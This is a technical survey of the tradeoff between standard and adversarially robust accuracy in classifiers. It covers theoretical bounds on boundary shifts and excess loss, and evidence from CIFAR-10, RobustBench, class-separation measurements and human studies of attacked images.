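Let h be the Bayes classifier, g any robust-optimal classifier at radius r, and τ the margin rate. Then

L₀* ≤ L₀(g) ≤ Lᵣ(g) = Lᵣ* ≤ Lᵣ(h) ≤ L₀* + τ

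The second and last steps hold because a classifier's robust loss is never below its standard loss and exceeds it by at most the mass of the classifier's margin area. All the losses in the chain therefore lie in an interval of length τ. This proves Theorem 1 of Chowdhury and Urner, which states that each optimal classifier is within τ of the optimum on the other loss.

With deterministic labels, the standard loss of g equals the share of inputs on which g and h disagree, so that share is also at most τ. With noisy labels, the share can exceed τ, as in the earlier example with two noisy halves.

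The chain gives a slightly stronger result than the theorem. The two excess losses add up to at most τ, because the intervals from L₀* to L₀(g) and from Lᵣ* to Lᵣ(h) do not overlap. The two-input example with r above d attains this bound, since the margin rate is 1 and each classifier is ½ above the optimum on the other loss.

The bound is far too loose when the data continue smoothly across the boundary. For the Gaussian classes with means −2 and 2 and a 20% minority, the margin rate at r = 0.5 is 0.046, but the robust-optimal classifier's standard loss exceeds the Bayes risk by only about 0.0005.

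The reason follows from the earlier formula for a small shift on a line, r|s₁ + s₀| / |s₁ − s₀|, where s₁ and s₀ are the slopes of the class densities at the Bayes boundary. The difference between the densities is zero there and grows at the rate |s₁ − s₀|, so the extra standard loss is the area of a thin triangle:

L₀(g) − L₀* ≈ r² (s₁ + s₀)² / (2|s₁ − s₀|)

Halving a small radius therefore cuts the cost in standard accuracy to a quarter, while the margin rate only halves.

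### Robust loss as a penalty on boundary length

In more than one dimension, the shape of the boundary matters as well. Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, start from the split of robust loss given in the first section, which they write as

Lᵣ(h) = L₀(h) + r · Perᵣ(h)

Here Perᵣ(h) is the boundary term of that split, divided by r. As r shrinks, Perᵣ(h) approaches the length of the boundary (its area in three dimensions, and so on), with each piece weighted by the density of the data there. The weight is the density of both classes combined because a strip of width r on one side of the boundary contributes its class-1 inputs and an equal strip on the other side contributes its class-0 inputs. For small r, minimising robust loss is therefore close to minimising standard loss plus r times the weighted length of the boundary. A classifier can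 lower this sum by rounding corners and straightening curves in its boundary, as long as this mislabels few additional inputs.

Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a disc of radius 2 and η(x) = 1 − |x|/2, where |x| is the distance from the centre. The Bayes classifier predicts 1 inside the circle of radius 1, and the Bayes risk is 0.25. The data density is 1/(4π) and the circle has length 2π, so the penalty is about r/2. Shrinking the circle's radius by a small amount s lowers the penalty by about rs/2 and raises the standard loss by about s²/4, so the best choice is approximately s = r.

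This movement comes entirely from the curve. If the boundary were straight and the densities changed across it in the same way, it would stay where it was. Morris, Murray and Kerrek Stinson use an exact condition for smooth boundaries in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*. In the plane it reads

(1 − κr) · p₁(at depth r inside) = (1 + κr) · p₀(at distance r outside)

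where κ is the curvature, or 1/b for a circle of radius b. When the boundary moves outward a little, it rescues class-1 inputs along a curve slightly shorter than itself and loses class-0 inputs along a slightly longer one. With κ = 0 this becomes the condition for a boundary on a line. For the disc, its solution is

b = ½ (1 + √(1 − 4r − 4r²))

| r | Radius of the best disc | Its standard loss | Its robust loss | Robust loss of the Bayes classifier |
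|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 0.025 | 0.974 | 0.2502 | 0.2625 | 0.2627 |
| 0.05 | 0.944 | 0.2507 | 0.2749 | 0.2756 |
| 0.1 | 0.874 | 0.2536 | 0.2992 | 0.3025 |

The margin rate here is exactly r. At r = 0.1, the margin-rate bound limits the increase in standard loss to 0.1, and the actual increase is 0.0036. Most of the increase in robust loss comes from the adversary making the problem harder, and moving the decision boundary recovers very little of it.

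The best boundary moves farther inward in higher dimensions because the surface of a d-dimensional ball curves in d − 1 directions, and to first order the effects add up. With the same η on a ball of radius 2, the boundary moves inward by about (d − 1)r, an approximation that can hold only while r is well below 1/d. On a saddle-shaped boundary, the effects of curving in opposite directions partly cancel.

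The penalty also selects among Bayes classifiers when there are several. If η is exactly ½ throughout some region, the boundary of a Bayes classifier can lie anywhere in that region. Morris and Murray quote an earlier theorem by Leon Bungert and Stinson, which states that, under regularity conditions, any sequence of robust-optimal classifiers with r shrinking to zero has a subsequence that approaches a Bayes classifier with the shortest weighted boundary.

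### How far the boundary can move

That earlier theorem measures closeness by the area on which two classifiers disagree. A small area could still include a thin spike of wrong labels that reaches far from the Bayes boundary. Morris and Murray rule this out by bounding the Hausdorff distance, which is the farthest that any point of one classifier's label-1 region lies from the other's label-1 region. They prove that in any bounded part of the space this distance goes to zero with r, and that in d dimensions it is at most of order

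r^(1/(d+2))

The exponent comes from the paper's argument for excluding spikes. Suppose that p₀ exceeds p₁ by at least δ throughout a ball of radius 2R. Then a robust-optimal classifier cannot assign label 1 near the centre of the ball once r is below a constant times Rδ^(d+1). The proof cuts the ball into thin shells and finds one that contains little of the label-1 region. Repeating this step improves the estimate of that region's volume by a factor of r each time, and about d repetitions show that the volume is too small to contain even a ball of radius r. At a distance D from the Bayes boundary, R and δ can both be roughly proportional to D. The threshold for r is then proportional to D^(d+2), which gives the rate.

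For a thousand-pixel image, this bound is almost uninformative. At r = 0.000001 it is still 0.986 times a constant, and halving it would require dividing r by a 302-digit number. Morris and Murray thought the rate could be improved and expected the true order to be r.

In October 2026, Morris, Murray and Stinson proved this for smooth boundaries. The Hausdorff distance is at most of order r if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most of order √r if it may have corners. The exponent no longer depends on the dimension.

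The theorem requires both class densities to be continuous, with some data everywhere. Near the Bayes boundary, the densities must not change abruptly, and the difference between them must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. The boundary can have corners but not infinitely sharp cusps. For the faster rate with straight-line distance, the direction of the boundary must also change at a limited rate. Smoothness is defined differently for other distances. For example, if the adversary can change each coordinate by up to r, a cube with its sides along the axes counts as smooth despite its corners.

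These conditions exclude both deterministic labels and classes with empty space between them, the two kinds of data that many people would consider easiest. They exclude deterministic labels because, if both densities are continuous and there are data at the boundary, the two labels must be equally likely there, so η passes gradually through ½.

The proof replaces the shells with a single cut. Suppose that a robust-optimal classifier answers 1 at some point a distance D outside the Bayes classifier's label-1 region, where class 0 is likelier. Remove a ball of radius R, and a margin of r around it, from the classifier's label-1 region. The class-0 inputs in the ball that counted as errors are now safe. The class-1 inputs that become errors can lie up to 2r outside the ball, in a volume larger by the factor

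(1 + 2r/R)^d ≈ 1 + 2dr/R

Removing the ball lowers the robust loss if class 0's advantage, which is at least proportional to D, outweighs this extra volume. A robust-optimal classifier can't be improved, so D is at most of order dr/R.

The last step is to choose the size of the ball, which has to stay on the side where class 0 is likelier. Near a corner, the proof uses a ball of radius D/2 around the point, so D² is at most of order dr and D is at most of order √(dr). Near a smooth boundary, there is room for a ball of fixed size that touches the neighbourhood of the point and extends away from the boundary, which gives a distance of order dr.

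### Whether the rates can be improved

Order r is the best possible rate for smooth boundaries. The disc above is an exact example, and Morris, Murray and Stinson use a shrinking disc for the same purpose.

The argument for corners is a calculation rather than a proof. It uses a right-angled corner where the data density is about 1 and the difference between the class densities equals the distance from the boundary. Replacing the tip with an arc of radius s that meets both sides smoothly shortens the boundary by (2 − π/2)s, or about 0.43s, which lowers the penalty by 0.43rs. But the classifier now mislabels the clipped tip. The tip's area grows like s² and the density difference in it like s, so the added error grows like s³ and is about 0.019s³ here. The best s is about 2.7√r, which moves the tip back by about 1.1√r. That distance is 0.11 at r = 0.01 and 0.011 at r = 0.0001.

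The calculation compares only rounded tips and uses ordinary boundary length in place of the exact penalty, so it makes the √r rate very plausible but doesn't prove it. It also shows that a large shift can raise the standard loss only slightly, because only a small area around the tip changes its label. The increase is about 0.39r^(3/2), or 0.0004 at r = 0.01.

### Which radii count as small

The theorem holds for every r up to 1, but its argument works only below some radius r₀. Above r₀ the result is trivial, because Morris, Murray and Stinson make the constant so large that the bound exceeds the width of the region considered. The standard loss can jump at these larger radii. In the disc example, when r reaches about 0.178, always answering 0 becomes better than answering 1 on any disc, so the label-1 region disappears and the standard loss jumps from 0.268 to 0.333.

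These constants depend on the dimension d. For smooth boundaries, the factor in front of r is proportional to d if the other properties of the data stay the same, and the proof requires r to be below a constant divided by d. The ball example, where the boundary moves by about (d − 1)r, suggests that the dependence on d isn't just a weakness of the proof. The constants also depend on how quickly the class densities separate near the boundary, how far that behaviour extends, and how different the densities are elsewhere. Nobody knows these quantities for photographs, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular r is small for a particular image dataset.

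A learner can minimise robust loss only on the examples it has. Morris, Murray and Stinson prove that the same two rates hold in this case with high probability if both labels can occur everywhere in a bounded region and the examples are dense enough. In d > 2 dimensions, the typical gap between n examples is of order (ln n / n)^(1/d). This gap must be below a constant times r^(3/2) for the √r rate, and slightly below r² for the r rate.

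Ignoring constants and logarithms, that means about r^(−3d/2) examples for boundaries with corners and slightly more than r^(−2d) for smooth ones. With ten features and r = 0.1, that is about 10¹⁵ and 10²⁰ examples. They suspect that roughly r^(−d) would be enough for smooth boundaries, which is still 10¹⁰. The learner needs this many because it doesn't know in advance where the boundary is, and so needs data in every small ball. A slower learner might do well with far fewer examples on data with more structure, but this theorem would not explain why.

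### Excess loss and boundary mass

Zhang and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on nonparametric classification, look at the loss instead of the boundary's position, and they allow the boundary to be much more complicated. They begin with a bound that holds for every classifier h and every distribution. Write e for its excess standard loss, L₀(h) − L₀*, and B for the mass of its margin area. Then

½ (e + B) ≤ Lᵣ(h) − L₀* ≤ e + B

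The exact formula for robust loss counts only the correctly labelled part of the margin area. This version counts the whole area, so B depends on where the inputs are and not on their labels.

We can check the bound one input at a time. Outside the margin area, the adversary cannot change h's prediction, so x contributes equally to the excess robust loss and the excess standard loss. Inside it, the adversary can always cause an error, while the Bayes classifier errs with probability ½ − |η(x) − ½|. The excess robust loss at x is therefore ½ + |η(x) − ½|, which lies between ½ and 1. There, x contributes 1 to e + B, plus 2|η(x) − ½| if h disagrees with the Bayes classifier. The excess robust loss is thus between half of this contribution and all of it. In the first threshold example at r = 0.05, e is 0, B is 0.1, and the excess robust loss is 0.09.

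A good robust classifier must therefore keep both e and B small. These aims conflict when η crosses ½ many times.

### Erasing or keeping small regions

If η drops below ½ on a short stretch of width h and is above ½ on either side, its smoothness limits how deep the drop can be. When η has smoothness β ≤ 1, it can change by at most a constant times h^β over a distance h. At β = 1 its slope is bounded, and for smaller β it can be rougher.

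A classifier has two options here. It can erase the drop by answering 1 throughout the interval, which adds about h^β · h = h^(β+1) to the standard loss. Or it can keep the drop, which creates a boundary and adds a margin area with a mass of at least order r. Whichever it does, the cost is at least a constant times

min( h^(β+1), r )

The two losses are equal when h is about r^(1/(β+1)). With β = 1 and r = 0.01, this width is about 0.1, so it is better to erase drops much narrower than that and keep much wider ones.

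The total depends on how many drops the data can contain. Zhang and colleagues limit this with a margin condition: the share of inputs with |η(x) − ½| ≤ t is at most a constant times t^α. A larger α means fewer ambiguous inputs. All the drops of width h lie where η is within about h^β of ½, so together they can cover a width of about h^(αβ), which leaves room for h^(αβ−1) of them. If αβ is below 1, this number grows as h shrinks. At the critical width, each drop costs about r, and the total is of order

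r^(β(1+α)/(β+1))

With β = 1 and α = ½, this is r^(3/4), or 0.032 at r = 0.01 if the constant is 1. If αβ is above 1, the difference is of order r, as it is for the disc. If αβ = 1, it is also of order r, but with an additional logarithmic factor when β is above 1.

This is the worst-case gap between the lowest robust loss and the Bayes risk, and more data cannot reduce it. But the worst distribution can be different at each radius, and the one in the proof has more and narrower drops as r shrinks, so the robust loss on one particular dataset need not rise like r^(3/4). If η crosses ½ cleanly at a few points on a line, the loss rises in proportion to r for small enough r.

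When the smoothness of η differs between coordinates, the adversary's contribution depends on the roughest coordinate, because the drops can all lie along it. The error from having only n examples depends on the harmonic mean β̄ of the smoothness across coordinates, and is of order n^(−β̄(1+α)/(2β̄+d)). Making η smoother in the other coordinates can therefore speed up learning without reducing the order of the adversary's contribution.

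### A limit on the standard loss

Zhang and colleagues then ask how low a learner can keep its robust loss if its excess standard loss must stay within a budget ε on every distribution in the class. For β ≤ 1 and αβ < 1, the answer has three ranges. The last column of the table uses β = 1, α = ½ and r = 0.01, with all constants set to 1.

| Budget ε | Order of the adversary's contribution to excess robust loss | Example |
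|---|---|---|
| up to r^(β(1+α)) | r^(αβ) | 0.1 for any ε up to 0.001 |
| between the other two | r · ε^(−(1−αβ)/(β(1+α))) | 0.046 at ε = 0.01 |
| above r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) | r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) | 0.032 for any ε above 0.032 |

The curve's shape depends on which drops a learner may erase. Erasing every drop of width h adds about h^(β(1+α)) to the standard loss, so the budget ε limits how wide the erased drops can be. With β = 1 and α = ½, the maximum width is ε^(2/3). Keeping the slightly wider drops leaves about ε^(−1/3) boundaries with a mass of r each, for a total of about r · ε^(−1/3).

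With a very small budget, the learner has to keep drops narrower than r. The margin areas of these drops overlap, so B stops growing, and tightening the budget further does no more harm. With a large budget, the learner can erase every drop that is not worth keeping under attack, so increasing the budget further does not help.

Zhang and colleagues work out a case with one feature, β = 1, α = ½ and a radius r = n^(−1/2) that shrinks as the sample size n grows. The best possible rate for the excess standard loss is n^(−1/2). Without a budget, the adversary contributes r^(3/4) = n^(−3/8), which is larger than the error from limited data and therefore determines the best robust rate.

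Now suppose that the learner must also attain the best standard rate, so that ε is a constant times n^(−1/2). This budget lies in the middle range, and the best robust rate becomes

r · ε^(−1/3) = n^(−1/2) · n^(1/6) = n^(−1/3)

No learner can achieve both the standard rate n^(−1/2) and the robust rate n^(−3/8) on all these distributions. The classifier fits a separate polynomial in each small cell of the input space, and the cells are about n^(−1/3) wide for the best standard rate and n^(−1/4) wide for the best robust rate. Using the wider cells means deliberately leaving out detail that the classifier could learn from the data. With a million examples, the widths are 0.01 and 0.032.

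The conflict exists but grows extremely slowly with the number of examples, n. The two robust rates differ by a factor of n^(1/24), which is 1.8 for a million examples and reaches 10 only at 10²⁴. At these sample sizes, the unknown constants could easily matter more than the exponents. Both excess losses go to zero as n grows, unlike in the two-input example with a fixed radius above d, where no amount of data brings both losses to their minimum.

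### Simulations and breast cancer data

Zhang and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated data, averaging over 100 repetitions. One simulation has 3,000 examples of a single feature between 0 and 1, with

η(x) = ½ + ½(x − ¼) · (1 − 2e^(−(16x−8)²)) · (1 − 2e^(−(16x−12)²))

This function rises through ½ at x = ¼ and then drops below it twice, around x = ½ and x = ¾. Each drop is about 0.1 wide. By the formula, erasing the shallower drop adds 0.016 to the standard loss, and erasing both adds 0.048. At r = 0.02, the smallest positive radius in this simulation, erasing either drop gives a lower robust loss than keeping it.

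For each budget from 0.02 to 0.1, the simulation selected the fitted classifier with the lowest robust loss among those within the budget. As the budget increased, the excess robust loss stayed nearly constant, then fell, then levelled off, as in the theorem's three ranges. The selection used the true η, so the simulation shows that the tradeoff exists among the fitted classifiers, but not that a learner could find the best compromise from data alone.

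In another simulation, with 400 examples, η crosses ½ only once, but very gradually. The cell width was chosen by either standard loss or robust loss on held-out examples. Choosing by robust loss gave a growing advantage under attack as r rose to 0.08 and increased the excess standard loss only modestly. When the width was chosen by standard loss, the mass of the margin area rose sharply. Near a gradual crossing, noise can make a finely fitted classifier switch back and forth between classes. These extra boundaries reduce standard accuracy only slightly but give the adversary many more inputs to attack. Some of the difference in this simulation therefore comes from limited data, not from a conflict between the two optima.

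They also compared their method, ALPHA, with four others on 569 breast cancer cases, 212 of them malignant. They used three features, the texture, area and smoothness of cell nuclei in digitised images, each converted to its rank on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing one feature by 0.08 therefore moves a case past about 8% of the others. They trained every method for r = 0.08 on 80% of the cases and tested it on the rest at 17 radii from 0 to 0.08, repeating this over 100 random splits.

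| Method | Test error, averaged over the 17 radii |
|---|---|
| ALPHA | 6.35% |
| Neural network with adversarial training | 6.79% |
| Neural network with TRADES, a 2019 method that weighs accuracy against boundary errors | 7.01% |
| Nearest neighbours after removing examples too close to the other class | 8.92% |
| A robust version of the single-nearest-neighbour rule | 9.61% |

The standard errors are between 0.17 and 0.24 percentage points. ALPHA was close to the two neural networks at small radii and had lower error at larger ones. The comparison supports the method on a small problem with three features. It can't show how much standard accuracy a classifier loses by being robust, because each average mixes attacked and unattacked cases, and none of the five methods was trained for standard loss alone.

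## Whether common image datasets are in the range where the two must differ

Most experiments on robust training use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph measures 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has three brightness values between 0 and 255. The usual adversary can change every value by up to 8, which is a robustness radius of 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. Networks trained against this adversary have lower standard accuracy than ordinary networks and still make many robust errors. This could be because the two losses conflict on such photographs or because the networks haven't learned enough.

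### The gap in trained networks

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists the accuracy of robust networks under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. If another attack reduces a network's accuracy further, RobustBench lists the lower figure.

| CIFAR-10 network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
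| Highest robust accuracy, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Mixture of an ordinary and a robust network, 2024 | 95.19% | 69.71% |

The record has stood since 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the leaderboard's 98 robust CIFAR-10 models in July 2026 and found none newer than 2024. The robust accuracies may still be too high. One 2024 network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a further attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

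The measured loss of standard accuracy depends on which ordinary network the robust one is compared with. The record robust network is only 1.1 points below the ordinary one in the table, but it is far larger, and its developers trained it with 300 million additional synthetic images. The best ordinary networks reach 99.5%, which is 5.8 points above the record robust network. Bunzel also compared each robust model with an ordinary network of the same or similar design. The average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and so a tenth as many examples of each. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, it was 8.5 points at a radius of 4/255.

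### Measured distances between classes

A robust loss of zero requires different classes to be at least 2r apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the separation between classes in four datasets. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single brightness value. For each training image and each test image, they found the closest training image of another class. The table gives the smallest distances they found, and the last column is half of the third column.

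| Dataset | Usual r | Training to training | Test to training | Largest r with no overlap in the training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The usual radius is below the limit in every row. A classifier that gives each point the label of the nearest class would therefore have a robust loss of zero on these images. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy in image classification comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic.

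They also showed that ordinary network designs can represent such a classifier. A network they trained on the CIFAR-10 test images reached 100% standard accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy on those images. But a network can memorise the images it was trained on, so this result is evidence of what networks can represent and says little about how accurate they would be on new photographs.

Yang and colleagues had to leave out a few images to get these distances. One SVHN picture appears twice, labelled 1 in one copy and 5 in the other, and another is clearly mislabelled. In Restricted ImageNet, three photographs appear twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog. No classifier can get both copies right at any radius, so strictly speaking the separation in these datasets is zero. But a single duplicate among SVHN's 73,257 images causes only one error, so such images do not explain an accuracy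 gap of several percentage points.

### Why a sample looks more separated than its source

The harder problem is that the theorem concerns every photograph that could occur, while the measurements cover only some tens of thousands. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that even if the full classes contain close pairs, such pairs must be rare, since none appear in the test sets.

One of their own experiments undermines this reply. When they gave the images random labels, the smallest distance between training images with different labels fell from 0.212 to 0.125 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.737 to 0.231 on MNIST. They took the drop as a sign that the real classes are well separated. But 0.125 is still twice what the condition requires at r = 0.031, and 0.231 is enough for MNIST at r = 0.1. The same argument would therefore imply that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for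 random labels, even though nobody can predict such labels for new images better than by guessing.

The classes are far apart because the images have so many dimensions. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 brightness values, and two photographs are close only if all 3,072 are close. If the images were pure noise, with each value spread evenly between 0 and 1, two of them would differ by less than 0.9 in a given value with probability 0.99, but in all 3,072 with probability 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Among 50,000 such images there are 1.25 billion pairs, and almost certainly none would be closer than 0.9. The classes would therefore look extremely well separated even if the labels were assigned at random.

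Real photographs are much closer together than noise images, but their average distance to the nearest image with a different label is almost the same whether the labels are real or random. In the CIFAR-10 training set, that distance is 0.479 with the real labels and 0.476 with random ones. A sample can therefore lack close pairs from different classes whether the classes are separated or overlap completely.

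### Lower bounds on the robust loss

Researchers can also compute the lowest robust loss on a sample, not just check whether it is zero. Bhagoji and colleagues did this for pairs of classes, using the pairing formula described earlier and 2,000 training images from each class. They matched the images of the two classes so that as few pairs as possible were more than 2r apart.

They moved the results for distance measured by the largest change in one value to an appendix because the classes were so far apart. For all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the distances in the table imply that a bound of this kind can first exceed zero on the training images at r = 0.106 (27/255), more than three times the usual radius. The best standard and best robust classifiers can conflict only if the radius is at least as large as the class separation, which is 0.212 (54/255) on these images.

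With straight-line distance, the bounds become positive at the radii studied, but trained networks already had more error than the bounds required. Adversarial training failed beyond a radius of 3.8 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, although the bound reaches the level of guessing at a much larger radius on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The networks failed at a smaller radius on the dataset whose classes are farther apart, which suggests that training was at fault.

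*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to many classes, where comparing images two at a time isn't enough. Suppose there are three equally common images, each from a different class. If the adversary can move any two of them to a common point, but never all three, the lowest robust loss for a classifier that may randomise is ½. If all three can reach the same point, it is ⅔. The method therefore lists every group of images with a common reachable point and solves a linear program. On benchmark datasets, Dai and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks fall short of the optimum by much more than in two-class problems. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the approach to training losses such as cross-entropy.

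All of these bounds apply to the sample, and on average they are too low for the distribution it came from. The best classifier for a sample can fit chance patterns in it, so its robust loss on that sample is on average no higher than Lᵣ*. A bound of zero is therefore almost no evidence about Lᵣ*, although a positive bound would have been evidence that robust errors are unavoidable.

### Estimates from uncertain labels

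Another approach uses the Bayes risk to bound the lowest robust loss from below. An adversary can ignore the label and move each input to a random point within r, so the lowest robust loss is at least the Bayes risk of the data after this blurring. The bound can be loose because random noise is a weak attack. For the two balanced Gaussian classes with means −1 and 1, blurring at r = 0.5 gives a bound of 0.168, while the lowest robust loss is 0.309.

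*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) quotes a formula from earlier work that also counts all blurred data near the boundary as lost. This can overestimate the loss. In the Gaussian example, the formula gives 0.316, which is more than the threshold at 0 actually loses. Both calculations also need the class densities, which nobody knows for photographs.

Zhang and Sun also point out that human annotators gave uncertain labels to more than a third of CIFAR-10 images, so an image does not always determine its label. But the uncertainty must usually be slight. Ordinary networks match 99.5% of the official test labels, so the Bayes risk is probably no more than about 0.5%. Noisy labels alone cannot account for a robust error of 26%.

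### What people see in attacked photographs

The robust loss always counts the original label as correct, even if the perturbation has changed what the picture shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues criticised fixed-radius robustness for this reason in 2020. Perhaps no classifier should be expected to name the original class of a perturbed image when people can't.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this on a network they trained, which holds the CIFAR-10 record. Under AutoAttack, the network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these images and rated their confidence as high or low. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence.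 By this rule, 727 images were invalid.

If people classified all the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, compared with the network's 73.7%. The attack didn't cause every human error, since the same people also misclassified more than a tenth of the 2,629 images in their original form, but their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked versions.

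In 39% of the invalid images, or about 280, most people made the same wrong choice as the network; a horse might now look like a deer, for example. The other invalid images no longer showed any clear object. These two cases have different implications for whether the losses conflict. If the adversary can turn a horse and a deer into the same unclear picture, the two original images are within 2r of each other. As in the two-input example, this raises the lowest robust loss, but one classifier may still minimise both losses. If the adversary can turn a horse into something that could occur as a photograph of a deer, the two classes come within r of each other, and the losses may conflict.

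The attacked image that people mistake for a deer might keep traces of the horse that they don't notice, and so might never occur as a real photograph of a deer. A classifier could then use these traces to label it correctly without mislabelling any real deer. Human mistakes therefore don't prove that every classifier must fail.

The human figures could also overstate how well people resist attacks. The attack was designed to fool a network, and one designed to fool people might succeed on many more images. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues in which small changes to larger photographs also misled people, and did so more easily when the attack used a robust network. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports preliminary signs that attacks at 8/255 can also change the class people see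 in CIFAR-100 images.

Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar limit by training networks of many sizes on varying amounts of synthetic data and extrapolating the results. They predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% and that matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the record network. The predicted limit is strikingly close to the human figure, but the extrapolation describes one family of networks and one way of training them. Another method could have a different limit, so 90% is not an estimate of the best robust accuracy any classifier could have.

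Two studies looked for disagreements between people and networks outside the usual radius. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet classifiers gave different, confident answers, and asked 60 people to choose between the two. For images built around a given classifier, its answer matched a person's choice 49% to 51% of the time, no better than guessing. The majority choice of other people matched a person's choice about 86% of the time. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes the opposite of an ordinary attack, a large visible change after which people can no longer recognise the image but the model's answer is still correct. Adversarial training did nothing to prevent it, though only five people took part in the pilot.

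Both studies show that robust networks' decision boundaries differ from people's. But neither set of images comes from the distribution the networks were trained for, so these disagreements don't affect the standard or the robust loss and aren't evidence of whether the two conflict.

### Image data with a known Bayes classifier

We don't know how accurate the best possible classifier would be on real photographs. To avoid this problem, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to each class of a real dataset and drew new images from the mixtures. Each Gaussian is wide in a few directions, along which faces or digits vary, and thin in all the others. Because the class densities are known, we can compute which class is more likely for any image. They built 12 such tasks with faces (smiling or not, for example)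 and three with digits. The Bayes classifier was close to 100% accurate on all 15.

The Bayes classifier's robustness depends on the thin directions, those in which a class varies little. Richardson and Weiss prove that if all the Gaussians are equally thin, and thin enough, the Bayes classifier withstands nearly every perturbation smaller than half the distance between the classes, regardless of the number of pixels. But if one class is thin in a direction where the other is wide, tiny changes are enough to alter the prediction. For example, if two one-dimensional classes both have mean 0 and their standard deviations are 0.01 and 1, the Bayes boundaries are at about ±0.03, so any input from the narrow class is very close to a boundary.

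They made symmetric data and data with one wide Gaussian added to each class. For telling male from female faces, an attack on the symmetric data had to move an image a straight-line distance of 3.3 on average to fool the Bayes classifier, and this visibly changed the face. With the wide Gaussians added, a distance of 0.9 was enough, and the change was almost invisible.

They then trained ordinary convolutional networks, the standard type for images, on the symmetric data. All 15 networks were accurate but easy to fool, although an accurate and robust classifier existed in every case. These are the average distances for the smiling task:

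| Classifier | Distance needed to fool it |
|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 3.14 |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 2.23 |
| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Support vector machine with a flat boundary | 0.58 |

Making the networks wider or deeper did not help, and neither did training them on a million images. When Richardson and Weiss trained the networks adversarially, standard accuracy fell as robustness rose. The support vector machines with curved boundaries, trained on the same images, were both accurate and robust. The networks thus showed the same tradeoff observed on CIFAR-10, even though the best classifiers for these images do not require it.

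This is the clearest evidence that an observed tradeoff need not come from a conflict between the losses. It doesn't show which kind of data CIFAR-10 is, because the generated images are blurred, each task has only two classes, and the result depends on how thin the classes are in directions where real photographs hardly vary. Richardson and Weiss report the same trend on real images, but the Bayes classifier for those images is unknown.

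### How much data robust classification needs

Even when one classifier has both the best standard accuracy and the best robust accuracy, it may be far harder to find than one that is only accurate. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove this with a simple construction. Each input has large features, each set to −1 or 1 at random, and one tiny feature. A fixed rule determines the label from the large features, and the sign of the tiny feature always equals that label.

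A classifier that reads only the tiny feature has perfect standard accuracy, but an adversary can erase that feature with a tiny change. A robust classifier must instead use the rule that links the large features to the label. The 26 large features have about 67 million combinations, and the rule can assign either label to each one. A million training examples cover at most 1.5% of them. Averaged over all possible rules, a learner does no better than chance on the rest, so its robust accuracy is at most 50.7%. But a classifier that uses the correct rule has zero standard loss and zero robust loss, so the two losses don't conflict.

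Prach and Lampert found that robust accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rose reliably with the number of training images, and they call the amount of data the main factor. Their networks could fit the training images robustly but did poorly on new ones. They also found that directions in which the images vary very little are enough for good standard accuracy. A robust classifier can't use these directions, just as it can't use the tiny feature.

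This is consistent with the experiments by Richardson and Weiss, in which a million images didn't help. Those networks were trained only for standard accuracy, which they already had, so training on more images didn't push them toward robustness. Prach and Lampert, in contrast, used networks whose design limits how fast the output can change with the input.

Yang and colleagues saw the same shortfall on CIFAR-10, where one adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 93% on its training images and 44% on the test images. On SVHN, they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce memorisation. With one robust training method, this raised standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%.

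### How much of the gap a conflict could explain

Between the 2018 network in the first table and the 2024 record, standard accuracy rose by 6.5 points and robust accuracy by 29.7. They could not both have risen if a conflict between the losses had been the only obstacle, because any gain in one would then have lowered the other. The 2018 network's standard accuracy was 7.6 points below that of the ordinary network in the same table, and at least 6.5 of those points were not necessary for robustness.

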